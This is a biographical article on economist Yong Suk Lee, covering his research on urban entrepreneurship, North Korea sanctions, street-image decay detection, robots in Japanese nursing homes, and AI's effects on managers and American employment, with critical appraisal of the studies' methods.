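# Yong Suk Lee: career and research on technology, labor and AI

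## From architecture to economics, and early research on cities, business and Korea

Yong Suk Lee is an economist who studies how new technologies change work, business and society. He is associate professor of technology, economy and global affairs at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. His fields include labor economics, entrepreneurship and the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), according to the Keough School of Global Affairs' profile *Yong Suk Lee*. He trained as an architect, and as an economist he studied cities, new businesses and the two Koreas before turning to AI.

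### Education and posts up to 2021

Lee earned a bachelor's degree in architecture from Seoul National University in 1999 and a master's in 2001. According to his CV (Lee, 2021), he then worked as a designer at Kimm and Lee Associates from 2001 to 2003, where the work included urban planning, and as a consultant on property development and finance at Hanmi Global from 2003 to 2005. He completed a master's in public policy at Duke University in 2007 and a doctorate in economics at Brown University in 2012.

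At Brown, he continued to study cities. He researched how exams and school districts in South Korea affect children's chances of ending up better or worse off than their parents, and how district lines create gaps in residential land prices. He also worked with the economist Andrew Foster on American nursing homes, which he later studied again in his research on robots. They examined subsidies that tie public payments to what a home spends on staff, and found that these raised staffing by about 1 percent on average, according to the abstract on Lee's Stanford University profile.

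From 2012 to 2014, Lee was an assistant professor of economics at Williams College in Massachusetts. On September 1, 2014, he became the SK Center Fellow at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. The post was in what is now the Korea Program, part of the Walter H. Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center (APARC). Stanford set up the program in 2001, when it appointed the sociologist Gi-Wook Shin as founding director. According to Shorenstein APARC's *About the Korea Program*, the program offers courses on Korea, runs seminars, conferences and research projects, and supports fellows and visiting scholars.

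When Stanford hired Lee, Shorenstein APARC's notice *Yong Suk Lee appointed SK Center Fellow at FSI* listed his duties as research, helping to expand Korean studies, and some teaching on East Asian economies and on cities. He taught the economics of East Asia from 2015 to 2021 and became the program's deputy director in 2016. His CV also lists a series of spring conferences he organized, on subjects such as Korean higher education, migrants in Korea, and North Korea. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's profile *Yong Suk Lee*, he held both posts until June 2021.

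### New businesses and city growth

At both Williams and Stanford, Lee studied whether new businesses make a city grow. Comparing cities with more and fewer new businesses cannot answer this, because a city with good prospects attracts founders and also adds jobs, so the two would rise together even if the founders contributed nothing. Lee (2016), in *Entrepreneurship, Small Businesses, and Economic Growth in Cities*, counted the small businesses that opened in each of 316 American metropolitan areas in 1993 and followed jobs, payrolls and wages there until 2002.

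To separate cause from correlation, he used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that shifts the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. He drew this variable from bankruptcy law. When the owner of an unincorporated business goes bankrupt, creditors can take the equity in the owner's home above an amount that state law protects, known as the homestead exemption. In 1975 eight states protected nothing, and eight others, including Texas, Florida and Iowa, protected the whole home. People who cannot lose their home risk less by starting a business. The differences between states go back to the nineteenth century, when thinly settled states used generous exemptions to attract migrants, so they should have little to do with what shaped a particular city's prospects in the 1990s.

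Among otherwise similar cities, Lee found about 11 percent more small business births where the exemption was unlimited. His estimates imply that those cities also had about 2.4 percent more jobs after ten years. If the exemption affected jobs only through new businesses, dividing the second figure by the first gives about 2.2 percent more jobs for every 10 percent more births. Across his main versions of the calculation, 10 percent more births raised employment by 1.1 to 2.2 percent, total payroll by 3.1 to 4.0 percent and wages by 1.8 to 2.0 percent.

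The result depends on that "only", which no test can prove. Florida and Texas grew for many reasons, and a state that once competed for migrants may have gone on doing so in other ways. Lee conceded that he could not rule this out, and tried a second instrument, the share of each metropolitan area that lies over an aquifer. Underground water supports farming, and a large farm sector seems to leave less room for new firms. With this instrument, the estimated employment effect was 1.8 to 2.1 percent. Two such different instruments are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount, which is the best reason to believe the result. The employment estimates are still somewhat fragile, because with each instrument the estimate loses statistical significance in one of the main versions, meaning that chance alone could account for it.

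Lee also checked whether the new businesses themselves could account for the extra jobs. In an average city, 10 percent more small business births meant 139 more small businesses and, ten years later, roughly 3,300 to 5,500 more jobs. About a third of new establishments last that long. To account for all the jobs, each survivor would need 71 to 120 employees, but the average new small business started with about six. Much of the growth must therefore have happened at other firms. This is a rough calculation, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

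Governments often try to get this kind of growth by guaranteeing loans to small firms. In *Do Government Guaranteed Small Business Loans Promote Urban Growth?*, Lee (2016) examined loans that the US Small Business Administration guaranteed over the same years. Cities with more of these loans grew faster, but the link disappeared once he looked at changes within cities and used instrumental variables. In an earlier draft, *Entrepreneurship, Small Businesses, and Urban Growth*, Lee (2013) also asked whether government-backed and privately financed businesses are complements or substitutes.

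### Substitution and complementarity

Those two terms matter for nearly everything Lee later wrote about robots and AI. A technology substitutes for labor when it does work people used to do, and complements labor when it makes people's work more valuable.

In a hypothetical office, ten drafters each finish two drawings a day, at $100 a drawing. If a program produces twelve drawings a day by itself and clients want no more than twenty in all, four drafters can do the other eight, so the program has substituted for six drafters. If the program instead produces nothing by itself but lets each drafter finish three drawings a day, it complements the drafters, because a day of each one's work is now worth $300 instead of $200. The office then has a reason to hire, provided clients will buy more drawings. If they still want only twenty, seven drafters are enough. Some workers can therefore lose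 their jobs even when a tool complements everyone who uses it, because employment depends on demand as well as on the tool.

### Teaching people to start companies

Universities try to produce founders more directly, with courses. Stanford began two such programs in the mid-1990s, one in its business school and one in its engineering school. In *Do University Entrepreneurship Programs Promote Entrepreneurship?* (2017), Lee and Charles Eesley, a Stanford professor of management science and engineering, used a 2011 survey of all living Stanford alumni to evaluate these programs. The survey drew 27,783 responses, a rate of 19.5 percent, and also included people who never started anything, whom most data on startups leave out.

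Graduates who had taken part in the business school's program were about 13 percent more likely to have founded an organization, and participants in the engineering program were about 10 percent more likely. But students who already want to start a company are the ones who sign up, so Lee and Eesley used the arrival of each program as the instrument. A business student who graduated in 2000 could join the program while enrolled, but one who graduated in 1995 could not, and the method assumes that neither chose the date with the program in mind. Lee and Eesley used graduates of Stanford's other schools over the same years to estimate what would have changed without the programs. They also checked whether the business school had begun to admit a different kind of student, and found no shift in nationality, optimism or the share with entrepreneur parents.

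The advantage vanished in this comparison. In the draft's main estimate, the business school program cut the probability of founding anything by 35 percent. When Lee and Eesley allowed each school its own trend over time, the effect shrank by nearly half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The engineering program had no detectable effect, but this was a weak test because the program had raised participation among engineers by only about 6 percentage points. Startups founded by participants in the business program failed less often and earned more. Lee and Eesley explain these results by saying that the courses help students find out whether they are suited to entrepreneurship, and that some sensibly decide they are not.

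That is plausible, and it fits other research in which people who learn more about their own ability start fewer companies. But the draft's effect sizes are implausible. It reports an effect of 7.7 on the logarithm of revenue, which would mean that the program multiplied a startup's revenue more than two thousand times. The direction of the findings is more trustworthy than the numbers, and the abstract of the published article, *Do university entrepreneurship programs promote entrepreneurship?* (Eesley and Lee, 2021), kept the direction rather than the numbers.

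At the Korea Program, Lee extended his interest in founders to national policy. With Hoshi and Shin, he edited *Shifting Gears in Innovation Policy* (2020), which covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. It was the first of three books from a Stanford project on innovation in the Asia-Pacific. The book argues that these economies grew by importing technology and backing promising industries, and that this stops working once a country has caught up. In *New Book Outlines the Role of Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, Shorenstein APARC's article on the volume, Lee described the region as "at a frontier with no trajectory to follow". He and his co-editors proposed growth through home-grown innovation and new companies, though financial systems and ideas of success in the region make founding a company unattractive.

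### Sanctions on North Korea

Hardly any economic data exist for places within North Korea, so Lee (2016), in *International Isolation and Regional Inequality*, used the brightness of the earth at night, which follows economic activity fairly well. American weather satellites have recorded it since 1992. Lee divided the country into 47,820 squares about a mile across and tracked each of them to 2013. He also built an index of sanctions that rises by one when countries tighten a type of sanction and falls by one when they ease it. The index fell to −10 by 2003, after a decade of negotiation, and rose to 4 by 2010 as North Korea continued its nuclear tests.

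He wanted to know whom the sanctions hurt. With each additional sanction, the gap in brightness between the capital, Pyongyang, and the rest of the country widened by 1.9 percent, equivalent by his estimate to about 0.6 percent of economic output. Manufacturing cities brightened by about 1 percent relative to other areas. The largest change was in Sinuiju, the main trading city on the Chinese border, where the gap grew by more than 10 percent. China did not apply the sanctions, and by 2013 it accounted for over 80 percent of North Korea's trade. Kaesong, the site of an industrial park run jointly with South Korea, grew relatively darker. Because the state tightly restricts where people may live, Lee attributed the pattern mainly to the leadership protecting itself and letting the harm fall on the countryside.

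These results all concern gaps between places. Lee found no relation between sanctions and the country's average brightness, so the study does not measure how much sanctions hurt North Korea as a whole. It is also hard to show that sanctions caused the gaps, because sanctions follow the regime's own behavior, and a government that is building weapons might favor its capital anyway. To address this, Lee used as an instrument the share of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee that belongs to the president's party, reasoning that a friendly committee makes sanctions easier to impose. The results held, but that share changes mainly with elections, and 22 years contain few of them. The published abstract of *International isolation and regional inequality* (Lee, 2018) is more cautious than the working paper's, adding "may" to the claim that sanctions increase inequality between regions.

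### Measuring urban decay from street images

Lee returned to images as a source of data in a project that was already on his 2021 CV and was published after he moved to Notre Dame. This time the images were taken at street level and analyzed with a machine learning model. In *Measuring urban quality and change through the detection of physical attributes of decay*, Vallebueno and Lee (2023) wanted a cheap way to follow a neighborhood's decline block by block, since surveys on foot are expensive and cities tend to track improvement more closely than deterioration.

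They chose eight visible signs: broken or boarded windows, garbage, graffiti, damaged façades, weeds, potholes, tents, and utility markings on the pavement. Over about a month they drew boxes by hand around every example in nearly 1,900 photographs, mostly from San Francisco, and trained an object detection model on them. They then ran the model on Google Street View pictures taken every few meters along each street, and added up its detections to create an index for each stretch of road. In San Francisco's Tenderloin district, where they used 57,695 pictures, the model detected tents on more streets in 2021 than in 2019. The results also suggested that 2014 may have been worse than either year, contrary to the impression from the news. However, Google photographs streets more often in some years than in others, so the yearly maps are not strictly comparable.

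The model's accuracy varies widely by city. The usual measure for such models, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the model finds more of the marked objects with fewer false alarms. The score was about 0.22 in both San Francisco and Mexico City. Without 200 training pictures from Mexico City, the score there was 0.12. In South Bend, Indiana, the city next to Notre Dame, it was 0.036. None of the training pictures came from South Bend, where the streets are greener and weeds were the most common thing counted as decay. Accuracy also varied by type of object. In San Francisco, the model scored 0.69 on tents and almost 0 on façades.

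Vallebueno and Lee nonetheless thought that the model had captured South Bend's recovery between 2011 and 2019, because its façade index improved on most streets. The model's façade score in that city was only 0.07, so this is hard to believe without a check on the ground. They themselves advised anyone planning with such an index to first report its accuracy for each feature in the city concerned. They also warned that a model could learn to associate decay with the skin color or clothing of people in the pictures, and suggested masking whole figures, since Google blurs only faces.

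## The move to research on robots, and what the studies found

Lee began studying robots in the late 2010s, while he was at Stanford. His World Economic Forum biography, written during those years, lists urban economics last among his fields and digital technology and labor as his current research. The dates of his papers fit that timing. His study of North Korea came out in 2018, and by early 2020 he and two colleagues had presented a paper on Japanese care robots to the American Economic Association. That year he also had drafts on robots in American labor markets and on automation in South Korean factories.

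Lee's reasons for moving to research on robots can only be inferred. Interviewed for *How to Stop Worrying and Love the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2021 Freakonomics Radio podcast episode updated in 2024, he discussed how robots affect work but not what drew him to them. He had already studied nursing home staffing with Andrew Foster, and he had suitable colleagues close by. Karen Eggleston, a health economist, ran the Asia Health Policy Program at his Stanford center, and Toshiaki Iizuka, a health economist at the University of Tokyo, had been a visiting scholar there.

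### Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

Most research on robots and jobs had looked at factories. Japanese nursing homes are very different because they cannot find enough workers. The government had forecast a shortage of 380,000 care workers by 2025. The work is hard on the back, and in 2017 the average care worker earned 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen.

The Japanese government counts a machine as a robot if it senses information, makes a decision and takes a physical action. Few of the robots look like people. Monitoring robots, the most common kind, are typically video devices or bed pads with sensors that alert staff when a resident gets up or falls. Transfer robots help staff lift residents, and some strap onto the caregiver's body. Mobility robots help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet, and communication robots keep them company.

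The three economists released the first full version of their first study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, in 2021 (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka). The journal version followed in 2026 (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues), with the same data and staffing estimates. Both versions use a national survey of 857 nursing homes in 2017, when 26 percent of them had at least one robot.

Homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff than otherwise similar homes without them. But they were also more likely to have a human resources manager and to be raising pay to keep staff, so good management could explain both the robots and the extra workers. The researchers therefore used robot subsidies, which differed among Japan's 47 prefectures, as an instrumental variable. From 2015 the central government gave each prefecture money for elder care, and some spent part of it on these subsidies, which usually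 covered half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). A prefecture typically set the number of robots it would subsidize each year, and the researchers divided this by its number of nursing homes.

The number of planned robots per home ranged from zero to 1.16 across prefectures and averaged 0.21. One more planned robot per home raised a home's chance of having any robot by 43 percentage points, so a home in a prefecture with an average plan was about 9 points more likely to have one than a similar home in a prefecture with no plan. The researchers then tested whether homes in prefectures with larger plans also had more staff, after adjusting for residents' needs, other equipment, management and the local labor market.

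Adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28 percent, nurses by 39 percent and total staff by 26 percent. These estimates were much larger than the simple comparison had suggested. The whole increase came from non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of regular employees did not change detectably. Robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem, which about a third of managers in the sample said.

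The 2021 version also reported that robots cut the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22 percent. Care workers' pay showed no clear change, but it was so close to the minimum wage that it could hardly fall. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka suspected that monitoring robots had reduced nurses' night rounds, and therefore their night-shift pay. In a government survey they cited, 32 percent of workers who had used such robots said they visited residents' rooms less often. If this explanation is right, nurses may have earned as much per hour as before, but the survey of nursing homes did not collect data on hours, so nobody can check.

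Without data on hours, it is also unclear whether the increase in staff meant more labor, because a home that replaces one full-time worker with two part-timers has more employees but no more labor. The revenue and wage figures suggest that something like this happened. The government sets the prices that homes charge, most homes are nearly full, and the researchers found no detectable effect on revenue growth. The 2021 version also found that robots reduced the share of revenue spent on wages by 7.7 percentage points. A home can hardly increase its staff by a quarter while spending a smaller share of the same revenue on wages, unless many of its employees work short hours or earn less. In their 2026 article, Eggleston and colleagues accept that staffing measured in full-time jobs may not have changed.

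The figures for non-regular staff are also hard to reconcile with those for all care workers. The estimate for non-regular care workers is 1.06 on a natural logarithmic scale, which the researchers describe as roughly a doubling but which means nearly three times as many. The average home had about 12 such workers, so it would gain about 23, whereas a 28 percent rise in all care workers would add only a dozen. Averages of logarithms need not add up exactly, but a gap this wide is a reason to distrust the sizes of these estimates.

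### How far the subsidies show cause and effect

Subsidy plans may be linked to staffing in ways other than through robots, since a prefecture badly short of care workers might have subsidized robots and also done other things to attract staff. The researchers found that labor markets looked much the same in prefectures with and without subsidies. They also adjusted for managers' views of how hard it was to hire, the number of elderly people expected in 2040, and other money from the same fund that went to recruiting care workers and improving buildings. They got similar results when they used the 2016 plans instead of the 2017 plans.

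The way prefectures drew up the plans poses a harder problem. Municipalities begin by asking nursing homes whether they intend to adopt robots, and prefectures then combine the municipal plans and send them to the central government, according to the appendix to a May 2026 working paper also called *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). A large plan may therefore partly reflect ambitious local homes, which could have been hiring more people anyway. The researchers cite the planning process in support of their instrument, since officials at several levels review the plans and robots are a small part of the budget, but basing the plans on what nursing homes intend to do seems to count against it.

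The test also relies on a single year, because too few prefectures offered subsidies in 2016 for the method to work, and by 2018 so many did that little variation was left. The estimated effects are very large for such small subsidies. The study counts a home as an adopter if it has even one robot, and it is difficult to see how a few bed sensors, each subsidized by at most $1,000, would lead a home to hire a dozen more care workers.

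An abstract for a seminar at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, adds to the doubt. It describes an analysis of the same 2017 data, also using subsidies as the instrument, that found little effect of robots on overall staffing or wages, but higher turnover among regular care workers. The 2021 paper's acknowledgments include participants in a seminar at the institute, so this was probably an earlier version of the study. If so, the main result went from almost nothing to 28 percent without any new data, presumably because the researchers changed their analysis. The study is decent evidence that robots did not reduce employment in these homes in 2017, but weak evidence that they created many jobs.

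The 2026 article has a new co-author, Ellie Xi, a Stanford undergraduate. According to APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, she worked on relating the original findings to newer research on care robots and AI. The article is more cautious than the 2021 paper. It omits the estimates for nurses' pay and the wage share, although the appendix to the May working paper still mentions lower wages for nurses. The 2021 paper concluded that robot adoption "does not reduce jobs", while the article concludes that it "may not". The university's news story made a stronger claim than either, that the researchers "could confidently isolate the technology's causal effects" by comparing staffing trends, but the data cover only one year and so contain no trends.

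### The surveys of 2020 and 2022

For their second study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, asking which robots each home had, which tasks the robots did and how residents fared. In a January 2020 survey, apparently the first of the two, they questioned more than 700 managers. Over 85 percent agreed that transfer robots reduce the physical burden on workers, and 72 percent agreed that monitoring robots relieve mental stress.

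The study appeared in the journal *Labour Economics* in January 2025. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) reported in the earlier working paper, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, that employment and staff retention rose along with robot adoption. According to their research brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, homes with 10 percent more robots had 0.24 percent more employees and about 0.3 percent more caregivers. Monitoring robots had the strongest link to staffing. The average home had 7.7 of them in 2020, and having twice as many was associated with 3 percent more caregivers, or about 1.2 people.

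This is far below the first study's 28 percent, but the two figures measure different things. One compares having any robots with having none, and the other compares having more robots with having fewer. Still, one extra caregiver is much more believable than a dozen. Both studies found the gains mainly among non-regular staff and linked robots to less trouble keeping staff.

The second study is most useful for its detail on tasks, because economists often assume that automation works task by task but seldom have data on who or what does each one. In homes that had adopted robots for communication, mobility or transfer, robots did a larger share of that work. Homes that had automated more of these tasks also employed more caregivers. The robots therefore substituted for people in particular tasks but complemented them in the job as a whole. Lee and colleagues concluded that caregivers put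 the effort they saved into the "human touch" parts of care.

Residents seemed to benefit too. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying in one position. Homes with more monitoring and transfer robots had more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists. However, homes that used mobility robots reported more falls. Lee and his co-authors suggested that frail residents can fall when they try to move around more with a new device. Another possible explanation is that homes where residents often fall are more likely to buy mobility robots.

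That ambiguity affects the whole study because it has no instrumental variable, so all of its results are associations. Following homes over time and adjusting for their characteristics removes some rival explanations, but a home may buy robots and hire staff because it is growing. The pandemic also fell between the two surveys. In the 2026 article, Eggleston and colleagues call these results "correlational, not necessarily causal". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, was less careful. The title of its *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) correctly describes a correlation, but the text says that productivity and revenue increased by 2 percent after homes adopted robots.

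### Whether Japan can stand for other countries

Eggleston and colleagues think their findings matter for other aging countries, such as Italy, Germany, China and South Korea. Many of these countries share the shortage of workers that probably explains much of the result. A robot that saves time in an understaffed home frees caregivers for other work, but a home with a tight budget and plenty of available care workers could use the same robot to employ fewer of them.

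Ownership may also matter. The law required all the homes in the first study to be nonprofit, while for-profit homes and chains are much more common in the United States. An owner who can keep the savings has a stronger reason to cut staff. Even in Japan, findings about individual homes may not apply to the country as a whole. If robots make a home a better place to work, it may attract caregivers from neighboring homes, leaving the national shortage unchanged.

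The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a further reason for caution. They have argued, as Eggleston and colleagues report in their working paper's appendix, that robots may affect labor differently in countries that develop them because their populations are aging than in countries that adopt them because the technology has spread. In their theory, robots never reduce wages in the first group, which includes Japan. The 22 percent drop in nurses' pay seems to conflict with this, and Eggleston and colleagues again suggest fewer night shifts as the explanation.

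### Industrial robots and American jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo are better known for a bleaker result about factories, that robots reduced both employment and wages. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they measured each U.S. local labor market's exposure to robots by how far its industries had adopted them, then compared changes in employment and wages in places with more and less exposure. According to Freakonomics Radio, they found that one industrial robot typically eliminates as many as six jobs.

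Lee and Jong Hyun Chung used the same method in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, which circulated as a draft in 2020 and later appeared in the *ILR Review*, a labor journal. Their data covered 11 years, and they allowed the effect of robots to vary within that period. According to a summary by Eggleston and colleagues, the effect on local employment eventually became positive. Lee's interpretation, given in APARC's *The Unfolding Relationship Between Human Workers and Robots in an Aging World* (2021), is that robots replaced workers at first and became more collaborative as the technology matured. He made the same point on Freakonomics Radio, where he said a welding robot is likely to be a different machine ten years later.

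The two studies can both be right if the effect starts out negative and later turns positive, because the average then depends on which years each study includes. Lee's explanation for the change is harder to establish than the change itself, because factory towns also go through slumps and recoveries. If a region is regaining jobs for other reasons, the effect of robots could look better than it is. The method also does not show how robots affected employment in the country as a whole, because it only compares places with one another.

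Even a real gain in later years would not undo the earlier losses for the people who suffered them. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who appeared in the same podcast episode, said that the people whose work disappears usually don't get the new opportunities. Research on individual companies points to a similar divide. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka noted in 2021 that firms that adopt robots generally employ more people in total but fewer production workers.

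In public, Lee and his co-authors have been cautiously hopeful about robots. In a column quoted in APARC's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*, they argued that technologies that frighten people in many countries could help others cope with aging. When the host of Freakonomics Radio suggested that robots might be workers' best friends, Eggleston called the idea "a little sunny".

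On the program, Lee gave the example of a construction company that had first built robots to replace workers who dug foundations. The job required 10 or 20 years of experience, and the company could no longer find people who had it. It ended up with a machine that let someone with perhaps one year of experience do the work of a 20-year veteran. Lee described this as augmenting a less skilled person instead of replacing a skilled one. That description is fair while veterans are scarce, but if they were plentiful, the same machine would compete with them directly and make their skill less valuable.

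## Notre Dame since 2021: AI, employment and managers

Lee joined Notre Dame's Keough School of Global Affairs as an assistant professor in 2021. He was probably promoted to associate professor between 2023 and January 2025, judging by the titles given in news coverage of his street image study and his second nursing home study. He is also program chair in technology ethics at Notre Dame's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good. According to his Keough School profile, he teaches the future of labor, quantitative methods, and the application, ethics and governance of AI. He won the school's award for teaching in its master's program in 2026 and is on leave that fall.

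Lee directs the Future of Labor Lab, part of the school's McKenna Center for Human Development and Global Business. The University of Notre Dame's *Postdoctoral Research Fellow, Future of Labor* (2026), a job notice for the lab, lists research interests that include how AI affects workers, teams and inequality, what it means for the dignity of work, how people can retrain, and the use of AI agents to do social science.

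On March 11, 2025, Lee oversaw a workshop on AI and labor policy in Washington, with more than a dozen experts from government, business and civil society. The workshop led to *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, 2025), a report that Notre Dame and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published that September. The report has 17 authors, and Michael Horrigan, president of the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, wrote three of its chapters, according to the institute's *Preparing workers for AI* (2025). The report is therefore a poor guide to Lee's own views on any one policy.

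The report offers lawmakers a range of options. According to Stowe in *New report provides AI policy roadmap to prioritize workers*, these include more flexible government data collection, teaching about AI from school onward, and automatic stabilizers, which are safety-net programs that grow or shrink as the job market changes. Stabilizers suit the present uncertainty well because they commit the government to extra spending only if workers need it.

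Lee also took part in federally funded research on how AI tools can improve worker safety and product quality in manufacturing. In a press release quoted on his Keough School of Global Affairs news page, he said industrial users would have to choose between complex, expensive general-purpose models and models fine-tuned for their industry.

### How managers respond to AI regulation

Lee began studying AI in companies before he left Stanford. A September 2019 draft by Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, described a survey experiment, in which researchers show different information to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. His co-authors were Benjamin Larsen of Copenhagen Business School, the Stanford economist Michael Webb, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court. The final version, *Does Information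 About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), went online in 2022.

More than a thousand American managers took part. Some read about a general AI law like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large firms assess their AI systems. Others read about rules from the agency that oversees their industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration, and a third group read about data privacy law. A fourth group read a reminder that existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights covers AI. The researchers then asked all the managers, including a control group, in how many business processes they would adopt AI in the following year. The average answer was 3.4.

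All four texts lowered that number and made managers attach more importance to AI safety, but none made them more concerned about layoffs. In their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, Lee and his coauthors add that the trade-off between ethical concern and adoption was sharper in small firms and appeared in healthcare and retail but not in the automotive industry. According to the abstract of the draft, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, rules from a specific agency reduced adoption less.

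Managers also divided up a hypothetical AI budget. Three of the four texts led them to put two to three percentage points more of it into planning an AI strategy, and they took most of this from buying AI products and training current employees. They planned to hire more managers but no more workers of any other kind. If real companies did the same, they would prepare for regulation partly by spending less on training the employees who most need to learn the new tools.

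The most revealing result is that managers planned to adopt less AI after being reminded of legal obligations they already had. The experiment therefore seems to measure how managers react to being reminded of legal risk, which is different from the effect of a law. An actual law could also settle questions that now make companies hesitate, and Brookings mentions that clearer rules for each industry might encourage adoption.

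### Which firms gain from adopting AI

*When does AI pay off?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines a 2019 survey of young high-tech companies in South Korea with administrative data. It compares each company's revenue growth with how extensively the company used machine learning, computer vision and language processing in making or developing its products.

Companies that used AI heavily grew faster. Those that were only testing it, or whose adoption rate was below 25 percent, showed no gain. The link between heavy use and growth was significant among companies that had also invested in databases and cloud computing, which AI systems need to store and process data, and among companies that did their research and development in-house. Lee and colleagues suggest that research tailored to a company's own business is worth more, and that companies are reluctant to share data and algorithms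 that outsiders could easily copy.

They interpret the threshold as a sign that AI takes time to produce growth. Electricity and computers also took years to raise productivity, because companies had to reorganize around them. But the survey recorded how much AI a company used, not how long it had used it, so the researchers had to assume that companies using more AI had also used it longer. Growth could also come before heavy AI use, since a company with rising revenue can afford more AI, more cloud computing and its own researchers. In 2019, companies usually had to build or train their own AI systems. The threshold may be much lower, or absent, for a chatbot that works on the first day without a database.

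### AI exposure and American jobs

If the benefits of AI arrive late, its effects on employment may too. Lee and Jacob Dominski, a researcher at Notre Dame's ethics institute, looked for early signs of those effects in government data. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (July 2025), they reported that employment had fallen in the occupations where AI's abilities had grown most.

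The study scores occupations by their AI exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do or assist with. A high score does not mean that jobs will disappear. Dominski and Lee started with O\*NET, a US government database that lists 20 to 30 tasks for most occupations. They then described five stages of AI to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The stages are the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT, early chatbots, models that also handle images, models that reason step by step, and agents that work on their own.

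For every task at every stage, the model had to work through the subtasks, estimate what percentage AI could perform, and rate its confidence. For each of 513 occupations, Dominski and Lee averaged these percentages across the occupation's tasks, giving more relevant tasks more weight. An occupation with two equally relevant tasks would score 50 if AI could do 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other.

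By GPT-4o's estimates, the average score rose from 25 before ChatGPT to 48 with the models that handle images. Writers' scores rose the most, by 42 points, and locksmiths' the least, by about 8. Claude gave higher scores but ranked occupations in much the same way. Dominski and Lee acknowledge that this agreement does not show that the scores are accurate. Scores for a few occupations fell between the first two stages, by as much as 11 points, although AI is very unlikely to have become worse at the work.

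They linked the scores to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the official unemployment rate. For each occupation, they compared average employment from October 2022 to March 2023, when ChatGPT was new, with the average for the same months two years later. Their equation was

Δy = α + βΔE + controls + ε

where Δy is the change in employment (or another outcome) in an occupation, ΔE is the rise in its exposure score, α is the change common to all occupations, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The number of interest is β, which shows how much worse or better an occupation did for each extra point of exposure. The controls adjust for the kinds of people and tasks in each occupation.

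With all the controls, when one occupation's exposure rose by 10 points more than another's, its employment growth was about 5.6 percentage points lower using GPT-4o's scores and 8.5 points lower using Claude's. Its unemployment rate rose by about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points more. These figures compare occupations, so they do not measure how many jobs the country lost.

The estimates change a great deal depending on the controls. The numbers in parentheses in the table are standard errors, which indicate how much each estimate could vary by chance.

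| Adjusted for | Employment change per 10 points, GPT-4o scores (%) | Employment change per 10 points, Claude scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.7 (1.3) | −0.7 (1.4) |
| Workers' characteristics | −4.7 (2.0) | −6.0 (1.8) |
| Workers' characteristics and types of task | −5.6 (2.0) | −8.5 (1.9) |

Without adjustment, there is no detectable relationship. Adjusting is reasonable because the most exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates' employment may have been growing for other reasons. But since the result appears only after adjustment, its reliability depends on the choice of what to adjust for. The survey is also not designed to represent individual occupations, and the main analysis includes some with only about ten respondents a month. Dominski and Lee warn that their standard errors are probably too small.

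Dominski and Lee's best check was to repeat the calculation for earlier two-year periods, all before ChatGPT's release. Of the 126 estimates, 11 were statistically significant, and only one of those was in the same direction as the main results. Exposed occupations are therefore unlikely to have simply been declining for years. The check does not rule out another cause that began around 2022, and Dominski and Lee mention interest rates and the recovery from the pandemic. They declined to call their estimates causal, though their abstract refers to "AI-driven shifts in labor".

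When an occupation's exposure rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary) more than another's, its employment grew roughly 3.5 to 5 percentage points less. Dominski and Lee found the link stronger among men and among workers under 30 or over 50. College graduates had smaller declines in employment but larger changes in working hours and job structure.

On October 14, 2026, by contrast, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted with AI's arrival either. The lab measured where people use AI, while Dominski and Lee measured what AI could do, so their results need not agree. But the Yale analysis came more than a year later, when a general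 loss of jobs should have been easier to see, which is a reason to doubt the 2025 estimates. A loss concentrated among young people could still be hard to see in the totals. Companies unsure about AI can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, which would hurt people looking for a first job.

### Managers and news of job losses

In late 2025, Lee returned to studying managers, on whom hiring and AI adoption both partly depend. With Dominski, Cassandra Merritt of Notre Dame and Christopher Hoy of the University of Melbourne, he tested how news about AI affects managers' plans (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025, *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, revised in March 2026).

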